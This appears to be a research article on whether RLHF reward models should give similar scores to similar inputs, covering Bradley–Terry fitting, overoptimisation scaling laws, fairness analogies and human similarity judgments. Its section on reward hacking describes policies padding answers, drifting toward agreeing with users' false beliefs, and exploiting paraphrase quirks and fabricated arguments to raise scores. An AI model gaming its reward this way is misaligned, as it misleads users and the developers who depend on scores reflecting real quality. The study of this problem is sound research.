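# Should similar inputs get similar rewards? Human similarity judgments and smoothness in reward models

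## What does a reward model do, and how does it get exploited?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to predict how much people would approve of the response. Training a chatbot takes far more judgments than people could supply at a reasonable cost, so developers collect a limited set of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score everything else. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

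A reward model should at least give similar scores to inputs that people consider similar. Mathematicians write this as a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much a function's output can change for a given change in its input. Reward models in use do not reliably meet it. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) took a prompt with two responses and changed a few words without changing the meaning. This reversed the order in which Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, then among the top models on the field's standard test, ranked the two responses. Another of their rewrites changes "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" to "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea", which would not change anyone's mind about which of two answers was better.

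The slip matters mainly because developers use the scores for training. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If one wording of an answer scores higher than another with the same content, training shifts the policy towards the higher-scoring wording, even if nobody knows about the difference.

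### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. A labeller sees a prompt $x$ with two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and picks the better one. People are often unsure and disagree, so researchers treat each choice as random, with probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that a labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$ (*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, 2024).

To get from that probability to a score, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it in two steps. Suppose every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Then write $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number, positive or negative. For two responses to one prompt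 this gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

The scorer itself is usually a language model with its last stage replaced by a small linear layer, which turns the model's final internal activations into one number. Fitting it means adjusting the weights $\theta$ to minimise

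$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. A pair in which the winner leads by two points adds about 0.13 to the loss. If the winner trails by two points, the pair adds 2.13, so most of the pressure comes from pairs in the wrong order. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same fit as matching the model's predicted win rates to the human ones. If seven judges in ten prefer one response, the best-fitting gap is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points, and if the judges split evenly it is zero.

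The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding five points to every response to one prompt changes no prediction, so the data fix rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. The scale is not free, since doubling every gap changes the predicted win rates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore shift each of their reward models so that the starting policy's average reward is zero. The free constant makes it hard to compare scores across prompts. If a question is reworded and the same answer is scored again, the preference data don't determine how the two scores should relate. Some developers instead fit their models to numerical ratings by least squares, which fixes the constant.

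The standard accuracy test for trained reward models is *RewardBench* (2024), a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The prompts cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the chosen response higher, so random guessing scores about 50%. The best models had reached 95% or more by the time Wu and colleagues examined them.

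*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when developers used them to train a policy. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder test built on new human-written prompts. Models score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original, and its scores correlate highly with downstream performance. Still, any test of this form checks only whether a reward model correctly orders pairs of responses that someone else chose. It does not check the size of the gaps between rewards, and a policy produces responses during training that no test set contains.

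### Two ways of using the score

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) nudges the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable, and the loop repeats. Developers usually add a cost for drifting from the starting model, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

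Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under $\pi$ than under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

This objective has an exact solution, in which the policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this solution as an idealised form of reinforcement learning. The free constant for each prompt cancels out of the probabilities, but errors in how the reward model scores different wordings remain. If the starting model writes two phrasings of an answer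 equally often, the reward model scores them half a point apart, and $\beta$ is 0.1, then the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring phrasing $e^5$, or about 148, times as often as the other. Real training stops short of this ideal but pushes the policy in the same direction.

Best-of-$n$ sampling does not change the model's weights. The starting model writes $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The resulting drift is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.2 for $n = 64$ and about 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. Wording errors affect this method too, because when several candidates make the same point in different words, the reward model's quirks determine which of them scores highest.

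Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ does, both to improve a policy and to make it worse. They warn against using KL divergence to compare how much the two methods optimise.

### Reward hacking and the test for it

Reward hacking occurs when a policy's score from the reward model rises but the quality people wanted stays the same or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual forms. Labellers tend to rate longer answers higher, so reward models learn to give longer answers higher scores and policies learn to pad. Labellers also like to be told they are right, and policies drift towards agreeing with the user, even when the user's beliefs are false. A reward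 model that is given only an answer and a plausible-looking argument for it can score an invented argument as highly as a real one.

Measuring this with people is expensive, because detecting small effects takes many labels. Gao and colleagues avoided this with a method that most later work has copied. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, and called these scores the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth for validation, and fitted smaller reward models, the proxies, to the rest. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$, and tracked the gold reward, which the optimisation never used.

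The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods (this $\beta$ is not the price of drift). For best-of-$n$ the peak therefore lies at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and any further selection does damage. The best-of-$n$ curve has more behind it than a good fit: the three settled on its shape from runs with $n$ up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with $n$ up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. The KL penalty was a disappointment. It halted the policy earlier along the same curve and did not raise the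 gold reward at any given amount of drift, a result they thought might depend on their settings.

Whether optimisation lowers the gold reward depends on the kind of error in the proxy. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Optimisation then partly selects for noise, and each extra point of proxy reward brings only $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ points of gold, where $X$ is the gold reward and $Z$ the noise. With equal variances, the gain is half a point. Under these assumptions the gold reward never falls, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall must come from a different kind of noise or from errors that are not noise at all. The same reasoning applies to wording. If the score differences between paraphrases behaved like this kind of noise, they would make optimisation less effective but would not lower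 quality. To lower quality, they would need to include occasional very large errors, or errors that grow as the policy moves away from the responses in the training data.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues reran the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-$n$ up to 8,192. The highest gold reward they could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fits nearly as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. They also prove that the reward has a ceiling of this form. The ceiling arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the best of $2M$ random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as $M$ grows. Squaring the number of comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

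The proof assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the quality of every other, which a similarity requirement contradicts. If a paraphrase deserves the same score as its original, then a human label for one response also provides information about similar responses. This is probably the best reason to hope that smoothness could achieve what more labelling achieves only at great expense.

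A weakness of all these experiments is that the gold reward also comes from a model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold standard in one set of experiments. In another, it attacks the same model, along with two other leading ones, and reports success rates above 80% at finding poor responses that the Nemotron model scores highly. A fall in gold reward is therefore good evidence that the proxy and the gold model have diverged, but weaker evidence of how people would judge the responses.

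But the rise and fall also appears well beyond the original set-up. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model, and cite a proof that it is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-$n$-like methods. Refitting the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less. Reward models that reason in writing before they judge do better on validation tasks, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them. The survey's explanation is that a single number compresses many human aims, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score.

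That fault is the reverse of the one in the Skywork example, where the same meaning got different scores. Policies can exploit both, but requiring similar inputs to get similar scores directly addresses only the Skywork kind. Whether this requirement is worth imposing depends on what "similar" means, who decides that, how far reward models already meet the requirement, and whether enforcing it produces better policies or only steadier scores.

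## What does it mean for similar inputs to get similar rewards?

With $a$ and $b$ standing for two inputs to a reward model, each a prompt together with a response, the requirement is

$$|r(a) - r(b)| \le L \cdot d(a,b) \quad \text{for all } a \text{ and } b.$$

The left side is the absolute difference between the two rewards. On the right, $d(a,b)$ is the distance between the inputs under some similarity metric. It is zero for inputs that count as the same and grows as they become less alike. In the examples below it runs from 0 to 1. The constant $L$ sets how much the rewards may differ per unit of distance. If $L = 2$, the rewards for two inputs at distance 0.1 may differ by at most 0.2 points, and at distance 0.5 by at most one point.

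The smallest $L$ that works for every pair is the Lipschitz constant. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the largest ratio of output distance to input distance, which for a reward model is

$$L = \sup_{a \ne b} \frac{|r(a) - r(b)|}{d(a,b)}.$$

A single pair of inputs can determine a reward model's Lipschitz constant. If the model gives nearly equal rewards within each of a million pairs of paraphrases, but its rewards differ by three points for one pair at a distance of 0.01, its constant is at least 300.

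The condition limits how much rewards can differ between similar inputs, but it doesn't require dissimilar inputs to get different rewards, so a good poem and a good proof may score the same.

### The same condition in fairness research

The closest parallel comes from work on discrimination. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) wanted a classifier to treat similar people similarly, for instance when it decides which credit card offer to show a website visitor. Their classifier $M$ assigns each person a probability for each possible outcome. For any two people $x$ and $y$, they require $D(Mx, My) \le d(x,y)$, where $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and $d$ measures how different the two people are.

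They remark that some classifier always meets this condition, because one that treats everybody identically does. The same goes for rewards. A reward model that gives every input a zero has a Lipschitz constant of zero and is useless. On preference pairs it does no better than a coin toss, at a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, per pair. Dwork and colleagues therefore minimise a loss subject to the condition, and the equivalent for a reward model is

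$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |r_\theta(a) - r_\theta(b)| \le L \cdot d(a,b),$$

with $\mathcal{L}$ the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs. The loss pushes better responses above worse ones, and the constraint limits how steeply the scores may rise on the way. The metric alone doesn't settle which inputs should score high. Given a metric of creditworthiness, as Dwork and colleagues point out, one advertiser may look for people with good credit and another for people with poor credit, and both can satisfy the same condition.

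Their metric is also specific to the task and measures how alike two people are in the respects that matter for the decision. A reward model needs the same kind of metric. A correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign are nearly identical as text, so if $d$ counted only the characters that differ, the condition would force a reward model to score them almost equally. A suitable $d$ has to put them far apart. Dwork and colleagues considered it one of the most challenging parts of their framework to justify access to such a metric.

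The parallel holds except for $L$. Under the usual distance measure, two sets of probabilities are never more than 1 apart, so a pair of people at distance 1 is under no constraint and the formula needs no $L$. Rewards have no ceiling, so somebody has to choose $L$, and that choice is difficult.

### Global, local, Hölder and exact versions

The condition as written is global, meaning it covers every pair of inputs. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) describes a looser, local version, credited to Petersen and colleagues, in which every input has some neighbourhood within which the condition holds. A function can then change steeply between clusters of similar items while changing gradually inside each.

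For text, the local version is only useful if it fixes a radius in advance, for example "all pairs closer than 0.1". Without a fixed radius, because texts are discrete, a neighbourhood can shrink until it contains only the text itself and any others at distance zero, and the condition then places no limit on how much the rewards of merely similar texts differ. The bounds add up along chains. If ten rewrites, each 0.1 from the last, lead from one response to another, then with $L = 2$ the rewards at the two ends can differ by at most two points, provided the radius allows steps of that size.

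The Hölder version puts an exponent on the distance. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data*, write it as

$$|r(a) - r(b)| \le L \cdot d(a,b)^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1,$$

and $\alpha = 1$ gives back the Lipschitz condition. With $\alpha = 1/2$ and $L = 2$, inputs 0.01 apart may differ by 0.2 points, against 0.02 under the Lipschitz version. The reward must still settle down as inputs become identical, but it may do so much more slowly.

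When $d(a,b) = 0$, every version of the condition requires exact invariance, $r(a) = r(b)$. Under the usual mathematical definition of distance, only identical items are at distance zero, but Dwork and colleagues require only that $d$ be nonnegative and symmetric, and that every item be at distance zero from itself. Two different wordings can therefore be at distance zero, and a reward model that meets the condition must give them the same score.

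The relaxed definition also drops the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Without that rule, a chain of short comparisons can limit the reward gap more tightly than the direct comparison does. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are 0.1 apart, $b$ and $c$ are 0.1 apart, and $a$ and $c$ are 0.9 apart. With $L = 2$, the direct comparison would allow a gap of 1.8 points between $a$ and $c$, but the two short steps allow only 0.4. Because the shortest chain sets the limit, a few distances carelessly set to zero could force very different responses to get the same reward.

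### What the condition guarantees

Suppose a reward model puts one response ahead of another by a margin $m$, and then someone rewrites both. The rewrite moves the winner by a distance $\delta_1$ and the loser by $\delta_2$. At worst the winner's reward falls by $L\delta_1$ while the loser's rises by $L\delta_2$, so the new margin $m'$ satisfies

$$m' \ge m - L(\delta_1 + \delta_2).$$

The preference cannot flip if the margin $m > L(\delta_1 + \delta_2)$. If $L = 2$ and both responses move by 0.25, the right-hand side is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. A margin of 1.2 would then shrink to 0.2 at worst, preserving the preference, but a margin of 0.8 could fall to $-0.2$, which would flip it. That flip is far from certain, because the calculation assumes that both rewards change as much as they can in the direction that reduces the margin.

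The same formula covers rewriting the prompt. Each input includes the prompt, so rewording "Name two animal species" as "Identify two species of animals" changes both inputs, even though the responses stay the same.

There is a matching bound for the preference probability. The slope of the logistic function $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is never more than 1/4, a fact that *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) uses in its proofs about a quite different problem. The probability of winning therefore moves by at most

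$$\frac{L}{4}(\delta_1 + \delta_2),$$

or 25 percentage points in the example. That is close to the real worst case when the contest is close. A margin that drops from 1.2 to 0.2 takes the winner's chance from 77% to 55%, and one that drops from 0.8 to $-0.2$ takes it from 69% to 45%. For a clear winner the bound is much too pessimistic: going from a margin of 5 to a margin of 4 costs about one percentage point.

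When wins are nearly certain, similar win probabilities can correspond to very different gaps in reward. A 98.01% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 3.9 points, and a 99.99% chance to a lead of 9.2. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) show in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* how this affects other comparisons. Suppose response $k$ has a 2% chance of beating response $j$. If the chance that $i$ beats $k$ rises from 98.01% to 99.99%, the Bradley–Terry model's implied chance that $i$ beats $j$ rises from 50% to more than 95%. A test that checks only whether win probabilities stay steady under rewriting can therefore miss large changes in the reward that reinforcement learning uses.

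### Scale and prompts

Multiplying every reward by ten makes every gap ten times larger, so $L$ goes from 2 to 20, but the ranking of responses stays the same and best-of-$n$ sampling picks the same winners. More broadly, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that choosing good responses only requires learning the reward up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any change that preserves the order. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does depend on scale, but multiplying $\beta$ by ten as well restores the original balance between reward and penalty.

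The value of $L$ is therefore meaningful only relative to the spread of the rewards, for example their standard deviation over typical responses. Alternatively, we can rewrite the no-flip condition as $\delta_1 + \delta_2 < m/L$. The ratio $m/L$ is a distance that stays the same when the rewards are rescaled, and a preference cannot flip if the total movement is smaller than this distance. In the example, the total movement is 0.5, and $m/L$ is 0.6 for the margin of 1.2 and 0.4 for the margin of 0.8, so only the preference with the larger margin is guaranteed not to flip.

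During training, shrinking all the rewards towards zero lowers a smoothness penalty on raw reward differences without improving how the model treats paraphrases relative to real differences in quality. The Bradley–Terry loss counteracts this, because the smaller gaps no longer match the human win rates, but how well it does so depends on the weight of the penalty.

Comparisons across prompts have a worse problem, because preference data don't determine the constant that can be added to all of a prompt's rewards. If the two wordings of the species question are 0.1 apart and get matching rewards, adding five points to every response under one of them raises the ratio of reward gap to distance from 0 to 50. The model is now much less stable by the Lipschitz measure, but it ranks every pair of answers to the same prompt as it did before. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that such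 a shift also leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

Any comparison across prompts needs a convention to deal with this. The strictest is to compare only responses to the same prompt. Asadi and colleagues define a version of the condition with this shape, in which one argument stays fixed while the other varies, but here it would give up on reworded prompts altogether. A developer could instead subtract from each reward the average that the starting policy's responses receive on that prompt. Or the condition could apply to margins, so that the lead of $y$ over $y'$ under one wording must be close to its lead under the other:

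$$\big|[r(x,y) - r(x,y')] - [r(x',y) - r(x',y')]\big| \le L\,\big[d(a,a') + d(b,b')\big],$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are the response $y$ under the two prompts, and $b$ and $b'$ are the response $y'$ under them. The free constants cancel on the left. This last convention asks only for what preference data can support, and it still protects the ranking.

### A single number cannot hold a whole geometry

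Suppose someone asks how to spend a free Saturday, three responses suggest a museum, a hike and a cooking class, and people judge every pair of suggestions to be equally different. The three rewards must either all be equal or have unequal gaps between them. If $r_1 \le r_2 \le r_3$, the gap between the lowest and highest rewards is the sum of the other two gaps. If all three gaps had the same size $g$, then $g = 2g$, so $g = 0$.

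If $n$ inputs all lie at distance 1 from each other, the condition confines their rewards to an interval of length $L$. If we sort those rewards, neighbouring ones are at most $L/(n-1)$ apart on average. With $L = 2$ and 101 inputs, the average gap is at most 0.02 points, which is less than the condition allows between two near-paraphrases, so close rewards are not evidence that two inputs are similar.

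*Metric-Fair Prompting* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the fairness condition to a language model answering multiple-choice medical questions, and also asked for dissimilar question–answer pairs to receive different predictions. The Lipschitz condition does not imply this second condition, and a single score cannot keep many dissimilar items usefully far apart at once. The method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B from 68% to 84%. But this gain is weak evidence about smoothness itself, because the condition was only an instruction in the prompt and did not constrain any computed reward. The prompt also gave the model two similar questions together, while the baseline gave it one.

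A reward can be similar for similar inputs, but only the representation it is computed from can preserve the full pattern of similarities among them. A reward is a single number, and three different numbers can't all be the same distance apart. Three points in a plane can be, as the corners of an equilateral triangle, and in $k$ dimensions $k+1$ points can be equidistant. The representations that Tao and colleagues worked with have 4,096 dimensions.

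The reward model's final linear layer connects the two: $r(a) = w \cdot h(a) + b_0$, where $h(a)$ is the representation of the input, $w$ a list of weights and $b_0$ a constant. The constant cancels when two rewards are compared, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|r(a) - r(b)| = |w \cdot (h(a) - h(b))| \le \|w\| \, \|h(a) - h(b)\|.$$

The reward changes only along the direction of $w$. The museum, the hike and the cooking class can be equally far from one another in the representation and still get the same reward, if the differences between them are all orthogonal to $w$.

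Asadi and colleagues prove that when one function feeds into another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of the two constants. So if $h$ moves by at most $K$ for each unit of human distance, then $L \le \|w\|K$, which gives a bound in terms of human similarity. If $\|w\| = 0.5$ and $K = 4$, then $L$ is at most 2. Anyone with access to the model can quickly compute $\|w\|$ exactly, but $K$ is hard to find because it depends on billions of weights and on a human metric that somebody has to supply.

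There is evidence that distances in the representations models use don't match human judgments of similarity where differences affect quality. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) found that, among response pairs in RewardBench, those in the reasoning category lie closest together in representation space. These include pairs of programs whose activations barely differ even though one works and the other contains a single logical error, which people see as a large difference in quality.

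For such a pair, a cap on $\|w\|$ is harmful because it limits the reward gap. If the two representations are 0.1 apart and $\|w\| = 2$, the gap cannot exceed 0.2, and the model cannot give the working program more than a 55% chance of winning. If 95% of judges would choose that program, the gap should be about 2.9 points, which requires either $\|w\|$ of at least 29 or a representation that separates the two programs better. A larger $\|w\|$ is a crude fix because it also magnifies every meaningless change in the same direction.

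Xie and colleagues found that in ordinary training, the size of the update from a preference pair grows with the distance between its two representations, so close pairs get weak corrections even when the model ranks them wrongly. Their method, NormBT, gives more weight to close pairs, and it improved results in the reasoning category by more than 5%. Whether a developer would call this "smooth" depends on how $d$ is measured. If $d$ is distance in the model's own space, NormBT works against smoothness, because it pushes hardest for a reward gap where the inputs are nearest, but it is right if $d$ reflects human judgments of quality.

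### Lipschitz rewards as an assumption

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the reward is Lipschitz. Asadi and colleagues make this assumption to bound how much errors in a model of the environment can distort its estimates of long-run value, and their bound is proportional to the reward's Lipschitz constant. Their states include positions on a grid, where distance has a clear meaning. Work on language models has adopted the assumption without such a clear measure of distance.

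Tao and colleagues, for example, expand a small set of preference pairs by adding noise to a compressed version of each response's representation, decoding the result, and training on the new points as if the original human label still applied. Their first theorem is a no-flip bound of the kind derived above. It limits how far a synthetic pair's margin can fall below the original's, provided the best possible reward function is Hölder continuous in the representation. To check this, they scored the pairs with a reward model trained on 100,000 comparisons. The average margin was 2.86 for the original pairs and 2.64 for the synthetic ones, and 93.9% of pairs kept their order. No person judged whether the synthetic points were similar to the originals. That matters because a small change in representation space can turn a working program into a broken one, as the coding pairs in Xie and colleagues'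 work show.

Their second theorem, which concerns when synthetic data reduce the reward model's error, relies on the same assumption, and the last step of its proof also reverses an inequality. With the inequality corrected, the paper's own estimates imply a benefit for fewer than about 66 original pairs, whereas the paper concludes that more than 66 are needed. The method did improve reward models in experiments with 1,000 pairs, but the theorem does not explain why.

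The assumption is informative only if it specifies how large the Lipschitz constant is, relative to the spread of rewards, and under which distance. The usual defence shows only that neural networks with bounded inputs and bounded weights have a finite constant. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) argues this way and calls the property natural in modern systems. The argument is correct but establishes very little, since a finite constant could still be 10,000. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues observe that every model has an effective constant on a finite dataset, namely the largest ratio of output difference to input distance between any two distinct points.

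*Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) is unusual in measuring the ratio of reward difference to distance. It does this for several reward functions, using distances in the latent space of SD-Turbo, an image generator. The maximum ratio was bound to be finite, so that result confirms nothing. The average was 8 to 14 times smaller than the maximum, which means that pairs with very high ratios were rare. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues handle such outliers by reporting the 99th percentile instead of the maximum, because it is more stable. If a reward model will face optimisation, these rare pairs deserve more attention, because selecting for high scores favours places where the score jumps. The SD-Turbo distances are also, again, the model's own and not based on human judgments of similarity.

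Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put the assumption to a different use. They suppose that the true reward, the one people actually have in mind, is Lipschitz with constant $L$. If two responses lie within $\delta$ of each other, their true rewards differ by at most $L\delta$. When the reward model puts them more than $K$ apart, with $K$ larger than $L\delta$, it must be wrong about at least one of them, and nobody needs a human label to know it. If a fraction $P$ of the pairs that the policy produces are this sharp, the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

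$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P.$$

With $L = 2$, $\delta = 0.25$, $K = 2$ and one pair in ten this sharp, the excess is at least 0.013. That is small compared with the 0.69 from random guessing, but the actual excess could be larger. The argument applies only to sharp errors. As Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge, it does not detect a reward model that gives uniformly high scores to a family of similar bad answers.

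The proof needs a distance between responses, which they acknowledge is "difficult to define for LMs". They suggest basing it on a representation that captures closeness in meaning, such as the hidden space of the language model being trained. Xie and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about that choice. If a working program and a broken one are close together in the hidden space, the true reward changes sharply between them, and a reward model that correctly separates the two would be counted as making an error.

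## Whose judgments of similarity should count, and can they be measured?

The Lipschitz condition assumes that a distance $d$ is already given. For $d$ to reflect how similar people judge things to be, someone has to choose a question, ask people, and turn their answers into numbers.

### From answers to distances

The simplest method is to show people two items and ask how similar they are. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, analysed such ratings for photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each. People rated the similarity of two pictures from the same category from 0 to 10. Each category has 7,140 pairs, and each pair received about ten ratings, for a total of 71,400 judgments per category.

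On a rating scale, one person's 7 may be another's 5. The triplet question "is $a$ closer to $b$ or to $c$?" avoids this problem because it requires only an order, but there are far more triplets than pairs. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, count $N(N-1)(N-2)/2$ triplets for $N$ items, compared with $N(N-1)/2$ pairs.

| Items | Pairs | Ratings, at ten per pair | Triplets |
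|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 12,250 | 58,800 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 499,950,000 | 499,850,010,000 |

In a second study by Marjieh and colleagues, each participant gave up to 200 similarity judgments. At that rate, rating every pair takes about 60 people for 50 items and about 2.5 million people for 10,000 items.

Researchers don't need to ask every triplet question, though, because once some items have known positions, the answer to each well-chosen question rules out part of the space where a new item could lie. Sucholutsky and Griffiths cite a result by Jamieson and Nowak that the minimum number of answers for placing one item among $n$ others in $k$ dimensions grows as $k \log n$. For 10,000 items in four dimensions, that is around 50 answers, ignoring a constant factor. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, the minimum nearly doubles. Smoothness also requires much less than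 a full map. A developer who only wants to know how far each of 10,000 responses lies from one rewrite of it needs 10,000 pairs, or 100,000 ratings at ten per pair.

Multidimensional scaling turns the answers into distances. The analyst averages the ratings for each pair, rescales them to a similarity $s$ between 0 and 1, and takes $1-s$ as the dissimilarity. A program then represents each item as a point in a space with a few dimensions and moves the points until the distances between them match the dissimilarities as closely as possible. A non-metric version matches only the order of the dissimilarities. Statisticians call the remaining mismatch stress. Marjieh and colleagues used four dimensions, the smallest number that brought the stress below the usual limit of 0.2 in all their data sets. In their map of the animals, birds lay near other birds, and reptiles near other reptiles.

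### Do similarity judgments behave like distances?

Distances between points in a space are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, so scaling imposes both rules even on answers that break them. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) gives reasons to think that people's answers often break these rules.

Symmetry was the clearest failure. Of 69 students in Israel, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three preferred the reverse. Other students rated 21 pairs of countries, and their ratings were higher on average when the question compared the less prominent country to the more prominent one. Tversky's explanation was that people match features. In his contrast model, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

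$$s(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A \setminus B) - \beta f(B \setminus A),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the features of the two items, $f$ measures how salient a set of features is, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. People concentrate on the item they are asked about, so $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, and features that only $a$ has reduce the similarity more than features that only $b$ has. On this model, a short summary is more similar to the full article than the article is to the summary.

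Similarity judgments also depend on context. Tversky asked one group which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, and 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. For another group he replaced Poland with Norway. Sweden's share fell to 14% and Hungary's rose to 60%, presumably because people now grouped Sweden with Norway. Asking about difference instead of similarity can also change the result. In one group, 67% judged West and East Germany more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were, but when another group was asked which pair was more different, 70% also chose West and East Germany.

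For the triangle inequality, Tversky adapted an example from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because of geography, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. This was an argument and not a measurement. Testing it requires a formula that links similarity to distance, and the usual one comes from Shepard (1987), in *Toward a universal law of generalization for psychological science*. Shepard's law holds that when people learn a response to one item, the probability that they extend it to another falls exponentially with the psychological distance between the two. Treating that probability as the similarity gives $s = e^{-d}$. Distances along a route add, so similarities multiply, and the triangle inequality becomes

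$$s(a,c) \ge s(a,b)\, s(b,c).$$

Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, collected ratings to test whether people's judgments obey the triangle inequality. For Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, 41% of 191 people broke the rule, compared with the 25% expected from random ratings. For razor, knife and fork, the figure was 59%. But only 4 of 19 country triplets and 10 of 21 other triplets had significantly more violations than chance, even though the researchers had picked triplets that they expected to break the rule.

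Shepard's law has held up well. Marjieh and colleagues found that an exponential curve explained 85% of the variation in similarity for animals, 58% for fruits and 65% for vegetables, more than a straight line did in each case. Shepard's and Tversky's approaches are also partly compatible. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) recasts Shepard's law in a Bayesian form that also covers a version of Tversky's model.

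Shepard's law provides a psychological argument for smooth rewards. Suppose people generalise "is a good answer" as the law describes, so that if $a$ is good, $b$ is also good with probability $e^{-d}$, and vice versa. Then the probabilities that $a$ and $b$ are good differ by at most $1 - e^{-d}$, which is never more than $d$. The probability of being good therefore satisfies a Lipschitz condition with a constant of 1.

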